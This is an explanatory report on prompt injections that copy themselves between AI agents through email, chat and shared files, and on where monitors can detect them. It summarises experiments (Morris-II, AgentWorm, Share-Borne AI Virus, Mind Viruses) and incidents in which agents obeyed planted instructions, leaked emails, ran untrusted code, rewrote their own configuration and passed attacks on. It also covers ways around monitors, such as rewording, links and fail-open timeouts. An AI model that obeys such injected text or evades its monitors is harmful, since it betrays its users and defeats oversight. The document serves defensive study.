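# Detecting adversarial content that spreads between AI agents through email and messaging services

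## How hostile text travels through agents' mail and chat accounts

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to do things such as open a mailbox, search a folder or send a message. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* cites a 2026 report by Menlo in which 36% of consumers had given agents access to their email and 31% to their messaging apps. An agent receives and sends content through outside services called channels, such as email servers, Slack and Telegram. Anyone who knows the address can put text into a channel, and the agent reads that text with the same model that takes its owner's requests. A stranger can therefore write a message meant for the agent rather than its owner. If the agent follows the message's instructions and copies the message into its own outgoing mail, the next agent to read that mail may do the same.

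A monitor is a component outside the agent's model that inspects this traffic and can flag, hold or block a message. Following a single email is the easiest way to see what the monitor has to detect.

### One email, from Alice to Bob

Alice and Bob each have an assistant that reads their mail and drafts their replies. A gardening club emails Alice about its spring meeting. The email ends with an instruction for any assistant that reads it to add a cheerful remark about tulips to every email it writes, and to copy the instruction underneath. This instruction is harmless, but a harmful one would spread from Alice's assistant to Bob's in the same way.

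1. The club's email reaches Alice's mailbox, and her assistant reads it.
2. The assistant stores the email in a searchable index of her correspondence.
3. Days later Bob writes to Alice about the meeting, and Alice asks for a draft reply. The assistant searches the index for related mail, finds the club's email and adds it to the model's input beside Bob's message.
4. The model writes a reply that contains the remark about tulips and a copy of the line. Alice sends it without reading to the bottom. Bob's assistant reads the reply and stores it in Bob's index.

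Bob's assistant now stands where Alice's stood after step 2. The passage from an affected agent to a new one is a hop.

Step 3 relies on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which looks up stored documents and adds them to the model's input. Software turns each stored email and the new message into lists of numbers, then picks the emails whose numbers are closest to the new message's. It picked the club's email because that email and Bob's message are about the same meeting. Alice did not choose the email and may have forgotten it, so the text can arrive weeks before it has any effect.

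### Why the model takes data for instructions

Alice wanted the club's email as background, but her assistant treated one line of it as a request. Databases once had a similar weakness, called SQL injection, in which an attacker types a command into a web form and the database runs it. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep whatever is typed into the form separate from the commands. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models offer no way to make this separation. A model receives one run of text and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all of it. Developers can put markers around the email or tell the model to ignore requests inside it, but the markers and the warning are part of the same text. He calls the model an "inherently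 confusable deputy" and thinks nobody may ever fully fix the problem.

A model can mistake a request in an email for an instruction to itself even when there is no attacker. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, simulated an email client with Microsoft's Phi-3-medium and told the model to summarise the mail and never act on requests in it. When an email from a colleague planning a team event asked the reader to send a confirmation, the model sent one.

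Zverev and colleagues also put a number on the failure. They took harmless test questions whose answers contain a word that would hardly turn up otherwise. One asks what people call a group of crows, and the telltale word is "murder". They placed each question once among the instructions, where the model should answer it, and once inside the data, where the model should only process it (judge its tone, for instance). The score is then

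separation = (questions answered among the instructions but not in the data) ÷ (questions answered among the instructions)

One measure of how well a model separates instructions from data gives a score of 1 to a model that never treats data as instructions and 0 to a model that makes no distinction. No model scored high on a set of 9,160 test items. Better prompts and further training either helped little or made the models less useful. The models date from 2024 and their scores are now out of date, but the measure is still a clear definition of what one would want from a model.

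Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked for the cause inside newer models. Developers label each piece of text by role, such as "user" for the owner's requests and "tool" for whatever the agent fetches. An email arrives under the tool label, which is supposed to mean that the model may use it but should not obey it. Ye and colleagues trained small classifiers to recognise the role from a model's internal activations, using identical text under every label so that the classifiers could learn only the label's effect. They then put users' messages from 200 real conversations under the tool label. In four open models, the classifiers still gave the user role a probability of 76–88% and the tool role no more than 20%, which suggests that the models treat text that sounds like a user as user text, largely regardless of its label.

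How strongly a planted command registers as user text predicts whether an agent will follow it. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where the command registered least as user text and 70% where it registered most. All four models tested had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, so the finding may not carry over to the largest systems.

Not every instruction in an email works. When Ye and colleagues hid ordinary injections in a web page, most of the models they tested followed 0–2% of them, though gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, followed 26%. An attack designed around the role confusion succeeded in 56–70% of attempts. They infer that models have memorised familiar attacks without learning to tell sources apart. If they are right, a model's success against past attacks is weak evidence that it will resist new ones, which seems to be the best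 reason for putting a monitor outside the model.

### Indirect prompt injection and the 2023 demonstration

An indirect prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in content an agent reads, which the agent then follows as if its user had given them. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the name. The attack is indirect because the attacker never types into the victim's assistant. An attacker can plant the text on a web page and wait for an agent to find it through a search. Email is more convenient because the attacker chooses who receives the text and when.

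Greshake and colleagues showed that an email containing instructions could make an assistant mail those instructions to other people. They built a mock assistant on GPT-4 with tools for fetching new mail, reading the address book and composing messages. The tools used content the researchers had prepared, not real accounts. The user asked the assistant only to check for new mail. The assistant fetched the prepared email, read the address book, and composed a copy of the email to all three contacts listed there, including the original sender. It then told the user that it had followed the instructions in the email.

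This demonstration covers only the sending side of one hop, since no second assistant read the copies, and the researchers reported no success rate. The model was also more likely to obey the email than it would be in a carefully designed product, because the application passed the email to it under the system role, which normally takes priority even over the user. Still, the model sent the copies even though the application's standing instructions included one to avoid prompt injections. Greshake and colleagues also report that their attack texts often worked on the first attempt.

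Another variant gave the assistant a simple store of notes that lasted between sessions. An injection made the assistant write part of the attack into its notes. After a reset, the assistant behaved normally until the user asked it to read back the last conversation, and then it followed the injected instructions again.

### How the loop closes

Greshake's assistant could write to its contacts on its own, so the text spread the moment the assistant read it and storage played no part. Alice's case is slower, and it asks for fewer permissions. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, worked this route out for email assistants of the kind found in Microsoft Copilot and Google Workspace. Their attacker can send a message and do nothing else, and knows nothing about the model or the index at the other end. For the attack to work:

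- the recipient's assistant must store the message;
- retrieval must bring it up when the assistant writes later mail;
- the model must copy it into what it writes;
- the model must also carry out whatever harm the attacker specified.

Many applications index everything that comes in, so they store hostile text automatically. They can then retrieve it whenever Alice asks for a reply or a new email on a related subject.

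Hostile text can spread even when the agent has no permission to send email. In Cohen and colleagues' set-up, the user sends the draft, and the hostile text shapes the body of the email but doesn't choose its recipient. Taking the send tool away from Alice's assistant would stop the Greshake version, but in the Cohen version the only obstacle left would be Alice reading the draft herself. The worst case is an agent that has retrieval, saved notes and permission to send. Retrieval can bring the text back long after it arrived, the notes can keep a copy even if Alice deletes the email, and send permission lets the agent pass the text to the next agent without any person reading it.

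Hostile text can also spread outside email. Its carrier is anything that holds it between steps, whether a message, a file, a memory entry or an indexed document. En Klype Salt's *Context Collapse, Part 3* (2026), a disclosure coordinated with Microsoft, describes a worm that spreads through Word. Antipov (2026), in *Prompt injection научилась размножаться через письма, файлы и комментарии к коду*, reports that OpenAI has shown an injection that passes on its own instruction through emails, files and code comments. *AgentWorm* (2026) moves the experiment from mock mail assistants to OpenClaw, an agent platform in actual use.

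### What makes a prompt self-replicating

A self-replicating prompt is an injection that also makes the agent reproduce it in what the agent writes. Cohen and colleagues define it by comparing the model's input with its output:

G(pre₁ ∥ j ∥ r ∥ m ∥ suf₁) → pre₂ ∥ j ∥ r ∥ m ∥ p₂ ∥ suf₂

G is the model, the arrow leads from its input to its output, and ∥ joins pieces of text end to end. The other symbols stand for pieces of text:

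- *j* (for jailbreak) overrides the instructions the model already has, so that it follows what comes next;
- *r* asks the model to replicate the text in its output;
- *m* asks for the malicious act, such as collecting private details from other emails;
- *p*₂, the payload, is the result of that act, for instance the private details themselves;
- *pre* and *suf* are harmless text before and after, and may differ between input and output.

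The output contains *j*, *r* and *m* again, which means that it can serve as the next model's hostile input. Cohen and colleagues write the whole chain as

Gⁿ⁻¹(pre₁ ∥ j ∥ r ∥ m ∥ p₁ ∥ suf₁) → preₙ ∥ j ∥ r ∥ m ∥ pₙ ∥ sufₙ

where Gⁿ⁻¹ means n − 1 runs of the model, each on the output of the run before. The payload changes from victim to victim, and *j*, *r* and *m* stay as they were. In the gardening club's line the request for a copy is *r*, the request for a remark about tulips is *m*, and the remark is *p*. The line has no *j*, since it asks for nothing that the assistant's rules forbid. Cohen and colleagues consider *j* the only difficult part for an attacker to write, and they note that people share such texts freely online.

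They named their worm Morris-II, after the Morris worm of 1988, and estimated that it would reach a new assistant about once in every five emails. (Cohen (2025), in *Here Comes the AI Worm*, the conference version, calls it RAGworm.)

In their experiments, Cohen and colleagues counted a copy only if the identical string came back. They point out that an altered copy might work just as well, so their figures for copying are a lower bound. Attackers can also start from many different versions of *j* and *m*. A monitor may therefore find the same string repeatedly within one outbreak, but the next outbreak may well use a different one.

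### Arrival, obedience and onward passage

A monitor may be designed to detect hostile text arriving, an agent obeying it, or an agent passing it on. These events don't always occur together, so a detection rate means little without knowing which one the researchers counted.

Hostile text aimed at AI agents has reached real mailboxes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* reports research of 7 October 2026 by the security company Barracuda, which analysed real phishing emails containing hidden instructions for the assistant that summarises the inbox. The instructions could make the assistant present the email as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and its examples don't show the text spreading from the attacked mailbox to other agents.

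An agent obeys hostile text when it acts on it. Many hostile messages arrive but are never obeyed, because the model ignores them. A warning about a message can also come too late to prevent obedience. According to TechRadar, researchers at Salt Labs emailed disguised instructions to Manus, an agent connected to Gmail, and Manus alerted its owner only after running the code in the email. This would be counted as a success in a test that measured only whether Manus detected the message's arrival. The flaw was later fixed.

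An agent passes hostile text on when a message it sends contains that text. This usually happens because the agent obeyed the text, but many mail programs quote the earlier message beneath a reply, so an assistant that ignored the tulip line could still deliver it intact to Bob's assistant. An agent can also obey an instruction to leak a file without passing any instruction on. Cohen and colleagues scored retrieval, exact copying and the harmful act separately in their experiments.

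Arrival is also counted in incoming messages, obedience in the agent's actions, and spread to other agents in outgoing messages. A monitor that catches 95% of hostile content by one of these counts may catch far less by another.

### Four ways to count a monitor's errors

As an invented example, suppose the assistants at Alice's company receive 10,000 messages in a month, 100 of them hostile. The monitor checks for the arrival of hostile messages and holds every message it flags.

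| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

Of the 10 hostile messages that the monitor missed, the assistants ignored 6 and obeyed 4.

- The detection rate, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of hostile items that the monitor flags: 90 of 100, or 90%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the monitor flags: 198 of 9,900, or 2%.
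- Precision is the share of flagged items that are hostile: 90 of 288, or about 31%.
- The evasion rate is the share of hostile items that pass the monitor and still achieve their effect: 4 of 100, or 4%.

Even at a false-positive rate of 2%, more than two thirds of the messages this monitor holds are harmless, and precision drops further as attacks become rarer. The evasion rate is lower than the 10% of hostile messages that the monitor missed, because the model did not follow the instructions in some of them. The evasion rate would rise with a weaker model behind the same monitor, so it measures the monitor and the agent together.

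Researchers sometimes compute the evasion rate per attacker instead of per message, and the two rates can be very different. An attacker who sends fifty versions of a message and gets one through that works has evaded the monitor, even though the monitor stopped 98% of that attacker's messages.

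## How far such text has spread in experiments, and in what form

A monitor has to recognise hostile text as it passes from one agent to the next, and the text may change form on the way. Alice's assistant might copy the club's line about tulips into her reply word for word, paraphrase it, or send Bob only a link to a web page that contains it, from which Bob's assistant would fetch a fresh copy. Researchers have made hostile text spread in all three ways. Exact copies and links remain effective over long chains of agents, while text that each agent rewrites tends to become less effective.

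### Copied word for word

Morris-II, the worm that Cohen and colleagues built, depends on exact copying. They tested it on real company email from the Enron archive. They built a searchable index of 100 emails for each of 20 employees, half sent and half received, and added the worm email to each index. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash then wrote 3,000 emails on the employees' behalf, split equally between new emails written from a subject line, expanded drafts and replies.

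With 20 retrieved emails in the model's input, the combined success rate for retrieval, exact copying and adding private details was about 20% for replies and expanded drafts. The estimate of one new assistant for every five emails comes from this figure. The rate was lower for emails written from a subject line because retrieval returned the worm email less often: it opened with a paragraph about Enron, which the subject lines didn't mention.

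The worm's spread generally depended heavily on retrieval. Searches that returned 70% of the index retrieved the worm email 77.1% of the time when it opened with text about Enron, and 19.5% of the time when it opened with a generic greeting. The software that turns emails into numbers also affected the retrieval rate. An attacker who knows nothing about the recipient would probably get the email retrieved less than one time in five.

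Cohen and colleagues separately tested how well the text survives repeated copying by passing it along chains of 20 employees, using each generated email as input for the next. They put the worm email into the model's input at every step, so the test does not account for the chance that retrieval misses it. The text and its payload survived more than 90% of the time up to the 11th hop. By the 20th hop the rate was between 40% and 80%, depending on how many other emails were in the model's input. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed near 100% throughout, while Gemini 1.5 Pro fell to 64%. In a real mailbox most emails would not carry the text onward, but an assistant writes many emails, and only one has to carry the text for the chain to continue.

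In the 2025 conference version, Cohen and colleagues report that each affected client (an installation of the assistant) spread the text to 20 new clients within the first one to three days. If one in five emails still carries the text, reaching 20 new clients would take about 100 emails, and the 20 carrying the text would have to go to different people who all use a vulnerable assistant. That speed seems possible for busy staff at a company that has given everyone the same assistant, but it would be too high for people whose contacts mostly read their mail without one.

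Copying also makes an attack harder to carry out, because each agent must reproduce a long text as well as do the harm. In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) tested whether copying is worth this added difficulty. They set up teams of agents in which the first agent read an email, PDF or web page and the others worked on its output in turn. They then compared an attack that copied itself from agent to agent with one that only made the first agent pass a command to the second.

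When every agent could see the whole message history, the self-replicating attack was more successful than the non-replicating one at scams, malicious links and manipulated content, by about 14% with GPT-4o and 209% with GPT-3.5 Turbo. It was less successful at stealing data once there were more than three agents. Lee and Tiwari think this is because copying the prompt added work to a task that already required several agents to cooperate. When agents saw only part of the history, the self-replicating attack was about 20% less successful than before, but the non-replicating attack rarely got past the second agent. Email between organisations resembles this partial visibility, since the recipient's assistant sees only what the sender's assistant sends. An attacker who wants to get beyond the first recipient or two therefore has a reason to use self-replicating text.

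Lee and Tiwari also ran small simulated towns in which GPT-4o agents chatted in random pairs. They started the outbreak by overwriting one agent's instructions. The text reached everyone in a town of 10 after about 5 turns and everyone in a town of 50 after about 11. It spread this far only because it also caused the model to rate it as an important memory, which raised its average score from 1.94 to 10 out of 10. Without the inflated score, the agents stopped recalling the text and it died out after three turns. As with Morris-II, the text had to be retrieved before it could spread.

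These models are all old now, but newer ones can still copy hostile text, as OpenAI disclosed on 25 September 2026 in a post titled *Self-replicating prompt injections exist*. The finding came from work with GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections and then used to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6. According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), in June OpenAI gave an attacker of this kind the additional goal of making the target model repeat the injection in its public output. The self-copying therefore arose because OpenAI rewarded it in training, not spontaneously.

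In the simplest example, a user asked an assistant to answer an email about a training session. The email contained a hidden injection, and the assistant replied in the wrong language and quoted the whole email, including the injection, below its reply. In another, the model deleted a report and copied the attack into a file. Both the attacker and the target in these two cases were based on GPT-5.4-mini. A longer attack in Slack worked on GPT-5.5, which followed a series of innocent-looking lookups to further instructions and then forwarded the injected message. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw no impact outside simulated tool calls. The examples show that recent models can be vulnerable, but not how often such an attack would work. OpenAI expects future models to resist better because they will have been trained on these injections.

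Exact copying is the easiest form for a monitor to catch, because the same passage appears in a message that an agent read and in one that it later sent. Cohen and colleagues' detector, the Virtual Donkey, looks for this kind of overlap. The passage may also appear in many mailboxes at once. However, the reply in OpenAI's first example would look much like an ordinary reply with the earlier message quoted beneath it. In some of Lee and Tiwari's attacks, the last agent left the copy out, so the user saw a malicious link and nothing suspicious around it. A monitor that searched only for copies would have to catch such an attack at an earlier agent.

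### Reworded by the model

*AgentWorm* tested what happens when agents pass the text on in their own words, using unmodified OpenClaw agents on a private network with a relay in place of the messaging services. The researchers planted the text in one agent and let that agent talk to a target. A trial succeeded if the target wrote the text into its main configuration file, ran the attacker's command after a restart, and then passed the text on when it answered a routine message. The success rate was 63% across 2,250 trials with five models, and ranged by model from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for MiniMax-M2.5.

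The attack succeeded more often when the affected agent kept trying. The agent could talk to its target for up to eight turns and make up to three attempts. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the later attempts raised the success rate from 54% to 78%. A monitor that blocks one message but lets the conversation continue may only delay the attack.

The affected agent spread the text by sending it directly, sharing a web address where it was stored, or recommending a skill, an add-on package from OpenClaw's marketplace. The researchers ran 30 chains for each of these three routes and stopped them after five hops.

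| Route | Success in single trials, all models | Mean chain length | Success per hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text sent directly | 55% | 3.0 hops | 74% |
| Web address | 51% | 4.1 hops | 86% |
| Skill package | 82% | 4.8 hops | 96% |

Text sent directly had the shortest chains because the models changed it as they passed it on. An order from a coordinator became a suggestion from a colleague, and the instructions for editing the configuration became vaguer. Direct text had succeeded in 96% of single trials on MiniMax-M2.5, the study's default model, so the relaying weakened the attack. The text changed even though, as a check, the sending agent asked the target to paste back its new configuration and corrected any differences. This check also leaves evidence, because agents that should be discussing work send each other blocks of configuration text.

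*AgentWorm* presents the rewording as a natural protection against exact matching, but its scoring searched the targets' configuration files for keywords specific to each payload. Some of those keywords therefore survived at least the first transmission. A defender wouldn't know them before an outbreak but might learn them from the first confirmed case.

Some agents passed the text on without doing any other harm. Kimi-K2.5 often refused to run the attacker's command after the restart, running it in 48% of trials, but it passed the text on in 55%. A monitor that watches only for harmful actions will miss these agents.

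An attacker can also prepare the text to survive rewording. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, used one model to write candidate texts, a second to summarise and paraphrase them as agents would, and a third to judge whether the instructions remained. The prepared texts kept more of their instructions to persist and spread than unprepared ones did. Heavy compression still degraded the exact wording, so a text can lose its recognisable phrases and keep its effect.

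Zha and Wang tested their worm on three open-source agent frameworks connected to services such as Slack and Telegram. An affected agent wrote the worm's text, or something equivalent, into a file of scheduled tasks. At the next scheduled check, the framework loaded this file into the model's context, and the model posted the text to a shared channel where another agent read it. The worm needed no human action after the first message. It affected three agents in a row within each framework, and also in a chain that crossed frameworks. Zha and Wang call this three hops, but their count includes the agent that the attacker reached directly. Their proposed defence, RTW-A, blocks the model from reading back text that came from an untrusted source.

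While the frameworks' maintainers work on fixes, Zha and Wang are withholding the frameworks' names and versions, the attack texts, the location of the vulnerable files and the compliance rates for each carrier. They say only that these rates were high when the framework loaded the text as user input and lower when it loaded the text as system instructions. They describe the benefit of the prepared wording only as a trend. They do report 100% compliance from GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two small and fairly old models. The work is good evidence that hostile text can cross between frameworks, but it gives a defender little basis for estimating how often this happens.

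The loosest kind of rewording passes on an idea with no fixed text. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) had six agents work on a shared coding project. They gave one agent a system prompt (its standing instructions) that made it believe in an idea and want to spread it, and let it send private messages to the others. They had developed this prompt over several generations, in which a model altered the candidate prompts and the researchers kept those that spread best. They counted an agent as affected only if its memory file clearly argued for the idea at the end of the experiment.

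Harmless ideas, such as concern for whales, generally spread more easily than harmful ones. The idea that AI systems should dominate humans spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Adoption was low when the first agent could reach only one other, which then had to convince the rest. This makes it harder for an attacker to spread ideas through an organisation by email, because few of the organisation's agents will deal with outsiders.

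Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a short warning about self-spreading ideas in each agent's system prompt made the agents almost completely immune. Adding the warning takes almost no effort and seems well worth doing. But it may not work as well against other attacks. A similar instruction did not protect Greshake's assistant in 2023, and a request to quote an email in full doesn't look much like a self-spreading idea.

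When the text is reworded as it spreads, a monitor can't find it by looking for a shared passage. It has to check whether an outgoing message contains the same request as one the agent received. Vocabulary may help a little. Papadopoulos and colleagues noticed that words such as "resonance", "echoes" and "mirrors" kept appearing in their prompts whatever the idea was, but the ideas seemed able to spread without those words.

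### Shortened to a pointer

The web address and the skill package in *AgentWorm* avoid the problem of rewording because each agent passes on only a short pointer, and the next agent fetches the full text from its original source. *AgentWorm* reports longer chains for these routes, which suggests how much passing a pointer helps the text spread.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) applied the idea to personal assistants that never contact one another. Each assistant works for one person and has its own memory. Text can pass between them only in files their users exchange, such as a report that Alice's assistant writes and Bob's assistant later reads. The attack begins with one poisoned file. An assistant that reads it may store the attacker's goal in memory, along with a rule that every file it writes must first go through an outside service. The service inserts an intact copy of the attack into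 each file before returning it, so the attack can reach the next assistant that reads the file.

The researchers simulated 36 groups of 3 to 12 people over 10 to 20 time steps. Half were workplace groups, such as a customer support team, and half were personal, such as people planning a party. They ran each group twice per model in OpenClaw. They then built three larger groups of 30 people, with three poisoned files and up to 60 steps.

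| Model | Assistants reached, 36 small groups | Runs that got to hop 4 | Assistants reached, large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 24% | 60–80% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 44% | 77–97% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 61% | 90–100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 76% | 90–100% |

An assistant counts as reached here if its memory held the attacker's goal. Fewer assistants also kept enough of the instructions to pass the attack on (32% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 71% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the small groups). The longest chains in the large groups reached hop 8, which means seven passages between assistants, because hop 1 is the passage from the poisoned file to the first assistant. The percentages are higher for the large groups partly because those groups had more poisoned files and longer runs.

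Assistants that read a poisoned file usually adopted the goal, at rates from 69% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 100% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Spread depended more on how often assistants opened such a file. In the large groups, a few files and assistants caused most of the infections. More than half of the affected assistants passed the attack to nobody, while the most active fifth caused 69% of the onward infections. One file written by a DeepSeek-V4-Pro assistant directly infected 14 others over 41 time steps. Clearing an assistant's memory would not have helped for long, because the file was still in circulation. An email monitor would need to scan attachments as well as messages, and to find old copies of a file once it is found to be hostile.

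The attack was expensive to develop against stronger models. The researchers tuned its wording separately for each model, and an AI agent did most of the searching. Tuning it for GPT-5.6 Luna took 4,002 test jobs. They stopped work on Grok 4.6 after 571 jobs because of the cost, when about 20% of runs were reaching a second hop. They argue that a bigger budget might have succeeded, as it had with Luna, and this seems fair. But every assistant in a run used the same model, so an attacker targeting an office whose assistants run on different models would need wording that works on all of them.

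The main attack also requires the assistant to be able to send files to an outside service. OpenClaw allows connections to any public address by default. If an organisation permits only approved addresses, the attack must rely on the assistants' own memory and wording, and it degrades with each hop. *Share-Borne AI Virus* suggests that the uploads could go unnoticed, citing the OpenAI agents that spent days inside Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. But nobody was monitoring those agents, so the incident is weak evidence about what a monitor would miss.

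The uploads are conspicuous. Between 96% and 100% of affected assistants sent files to the attacker's service, and many unrelated assistants contacting the same unfamiliar address would be hard to explain innocently. The service also returns much the same text each time, so a monitor can search the files for a specific passage.

Other pointers leave less evidence. If a message contains only a web address, a monitor reading the message can't see the text on the page, and the attacker can change the page after the monitor has checked it. A recommended skill is even harder to judge, because the package comes from a marketplace that the agents already use. In both cases, the monitor must inspect the content as the agent fetches it.

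### Evidence from public systems

Hostile text aimed at agents is fairly common in public. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a count by Michael Riegler and Sushant Gautam, who found 506 posts containing prompt injections within 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Agents could read these posts, but the count doesn't show that any agent obeyed the injections or passed them on.

There is much less evidence of spread outside experiments. CBINEWS reports that OpenAI had no sign of self-replicating injections in real security incidents, or anywhere outside its training environments. Matsuoka's *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviewed evidence up to 5 August 2026 and graded it to separate laboratory demonstrations from real incidents. It found no public case of a complete attack in which a hidden instruction lies dormant in many agents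 until a later message triggers it and they destroy data together. This does not rule out worms, since hostile text could spread between mailboxes without lying dormant or destroying anything.

The laboratory rates can't fill this gap. Cohen and colleagues placed the worm email directly in each index and treated every draft as sent, so their figures don't account for a spam filter that stops the email or a user who deletes the strange paragraph at the end of a draft. *AgentWorm*, *Mind Viruses* and the simulated-town studies planted the hostile text in the first agent, so they didn't test whether an attacker could get it there. Even with an accurate rate of spread, a company couldn't predict how many hostile messages to expect in a month, because that also depends on how many people attempt an attack.

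The lack of confirmed cases is only mildly reassuring. Confirming that text had spread from Alice's assistant to Bob's would require a record of what Alice's assistant read, what it then sent, and what Bob's assistant did with it. Alice and Bob may work for different companies, and perhaps neither company keeps such a record.

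## Where to place the monitor

A monitor can contribute to such a record only if the traffic passes through it. For the gardening club's email, a monitor could sit at any of six points: the mail service, the indexing step, the model's input, the tool call that the assistant proposes, the finished reply to Bob, and the exit from Alice's network. An early monitor can prevent more, but it has less evidence because the assistant hasn't done anything yet. A later monitor can inspect what the assistant is doing, but may have very little time to stop it.

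### Before the model reads the email

The mail service handles the club's email before any agent does. A monitor there can scan the sender, body and attachments, and can quarantine the whole message. It needs to scan the email's underlying code as well as the text Alice would see. ReversingLabs reports that researchers at Forcepoint X-Labs hid instructions in an email's formatting and changed an AI summary of it without any sign to the reader, though their test summariser had no protection of its own. A delay of a few seconds hardly matters for email, but it matters more in chat. The monitor's main weakness is that it has no information about what the assistant will use the email for. A line asking the reader to forward the message could be an attack or a reasonable request from the club's secretary.

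The assistant then stores the email in its index, or writes a note about it to memory. Indexing can run in the background, so a slow, careful check barely delays the user. The monitor can refuse to store the item, or store it with a label giving its source. A monitor that also covers the agent's own files could have caught the agents in *AgentWorm* writing hostile text into their configuration, and those in Zha and Wang's study writing it into a file of scheduled tasks. But keeping an email out of the index doesn't protect an assistant that reads new mail directly, as Greshake's did. The monitor also has to check the email before anyone knows which question will retrieve it.

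When Bob writes days later, retrieval adds the club's email to the model's input alongside his message. A monitor on that input can check Alice's request, Bob's message, the retrieved emails and any saved notes together. Because the input combines text from every channel, the monitor can also catch instructions that arrived in a shared document or on a web page, and remove them before the model reads them. However, it has to run before each call to the model, while Alice waits, and it will inspect the same old emails each time they are retrieved. It still can't determine whether the model would have obeyed the instructions it finds.

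### After the model has read it

If the model does obey, it may propose a tool call, such as sending a message or running some code. A monitor can compare the proposed call with Alice's request and block the call before it runs. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula et al., 2026) describes the host, which is the application that runs the agent, as the last programmable control point before a tool runs. But a monitor that checks only tool calls will miss a reply that the assistant drafts and Alice sends herself, because no tool call is involved.

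Microsoft added a check of this kind to Copilot Studio, its product for building agents, in September 2025, according to Visual Studio Magazine (2025). Before the agent acts, Copilot Studio sends an outside monitor the user's prompt, the chat history and the tool's input values. Microsoft (2026) says that its own monitor, Defender, also receives the outputs of earlier steps. The monitor has one second to answer. If it blocks the tool call, the agent stops and tells the user. If it doesn't answer in time, the agent treats the call as approved, although *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector*, CrowdStrike's documentation for its own monitor, describes a setting that blocks the call instead. Without that setting, calls would go through unchecked when the monitor was too overloaded to answer in time.

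After the tool call, the mail program may add a signature, attachments and the quoted thread to the reply, and the thread may include the club's line. A monitor on outgoing mail can read all of this and hold the message, and Bob probably won't notice a delay of several seconds. But to recognise copied text, the monitor needs a record of what the assistant has read, which an ordinary mail server doesn't have.

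It also misses anything that leaves by another route. Willison, in *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, describes an attack on a mail assistant whose user had asked only for a summary of recent mail. An injected email made the assistant submit the contents of dozens of other emails to an attacker's online form. The data left in a request to load an image, so there was no outgoing message to inspect. (Superhuman has fixed the flaw.)

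A monitor at the network exit could have inspected that request. Checking only the destination probably wouldn't have blocked it, because the request went to a Google address that the application already allowed. The monitor would have had to examine the request's contents, without access to what the user had asked for. A monitor there can still cut the connection, but only after the agent has followed the adversarial instructions.

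### A warning that came too late

The Manus case shows why it matters when a monitor intervenes. Manus runs in the cloud and connects directly to its owner's accounts. According to TechRadar, Salt Labs first emailed Manus a hidden but undisguised instruction, and Manus told its owner that the email was malicious. The researchers concluded that Manus had been trying to follow the instruction, and that a security mechanism stepped in only when it recognised the action as potentially dangerous.

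They then tested what would happen if the mechanism didn't recognise the danger, by sending the disguised instruction that Manus carried out before warning its owner. Manus apparently tried to decode the text to display it, and in doing so ran the code it contained on a server. The code was a harmless statement, but an attacker could have run damaging code the same way.

A monitor that inspected the email on arrival might well have missed the disguised instruction too. A monitor on tool calls could have caught the attack more easily, since running code from a stranger's email is suspicious whatever the code does. But it would have had to hold the call until it reached a decision. An alert sent while the code runs helps the owner clean up and gives investigators a record, but it doesn't prevent the attack. Salt Labs concluded that inspecting prompts and model behaviour isn't enough, and that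 security has to cover what the agent does with its tools.

### How a proxy checks a tool call

A proxy is a program that relays everything between an agent and its tools. Suppose Alice's assistant is allowed to send mail, and reaches the mail tool through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. Her company has put a proxy, or MCP gateway, in front of the tool. When the assistant tries to send the reply to Bob:

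1. The proxy intercepts the call. The assistant's settings give the proxy's address in place of the mail tool's, so the call goes there first.
2. The proxy parses the call. An MCP call is a structured message that names the tool and lists its arguments, so the proxy can separate the recipient, subject, body and attachments.
3. The proxy inspects the fields. It might check the recipient against a list of approved addresses, and the body for text copied from earlier mail.
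4. The proxy allows the call, rewrites it or holds it. To rewrite the call, it might delete the copied line and send the rest. To hold it, it keeps the call back until a person approves.

The tool's result comes back through the proxy, which can inspect it in the same way. A proxy in front of a tool that fetches mail therefore also covers part of the model's input. It doesn't cover notes the assistant keeps in its own memory, or an email Alice pastes into the conversation.

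An MCP call doesn't have to include Alice's request. Without it, a proxy can see that the assistant is trying to email Bob but can't tell whether Alice asked for this. That is a good reason to put the check inside the host, or at least to have the host pass the request to the proxy. Rostamzadeh and colleagues found that existing defences mostly protect the tools and leave gaps at the host and in the network connection, but they compared what the defences are designed to do and didn't measure how well they work.

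Some products can't carry out all of step 4. CrowdStrike notes that Copilot Studio's interface accepts only an allow or block decision on the whole call. If an administrator writes a rule to remove part of a call, the rule reports the problem and lets the call through unchanged.

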